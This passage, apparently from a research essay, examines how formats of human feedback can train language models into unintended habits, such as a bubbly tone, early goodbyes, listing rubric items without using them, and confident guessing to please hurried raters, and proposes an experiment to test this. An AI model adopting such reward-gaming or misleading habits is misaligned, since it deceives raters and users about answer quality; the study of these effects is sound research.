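| "Love" reactions | Whether the user had finished talking | A bubbly tone and early goodbyes |
| Penalties for unwanted edits | Edits the agent should have made | Questions in place of edits |

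The table can't show that the format itself caused the difference, because the models, tasks and sources of feedback differed too. It does suggest problems to look for with other formats. A rubric might teach a model to mention every item on the list without using any of them well, and step labels might teach it to write many small steps that are easy to approve. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction with hurried human raters.

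CH-Wang and colleagues found that more detailed feedback, in the form of marked passages, can produce a model that people prefer, but that preference doesn't show what habits the model picked up. Wen and colleagues did see misleading habits, but their reviewers judged only whether an answer was right, so the study doesn't show whether detailed feedback would prevent those habits.

Researchers could test what a model learns from hurried judgments by giving the same raters the same time limit, having them judge the same responses in different formats, and training a copy of one model on each set of judgments. Experts with no time limit would then count the errors in each copy's answers. They shouldn't use any of the training formats to do this, because a format can favor models trained with it. The researchers should also include questions that the model can't answer, where a confident guess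 would be the easiest way to please a hurried rater.
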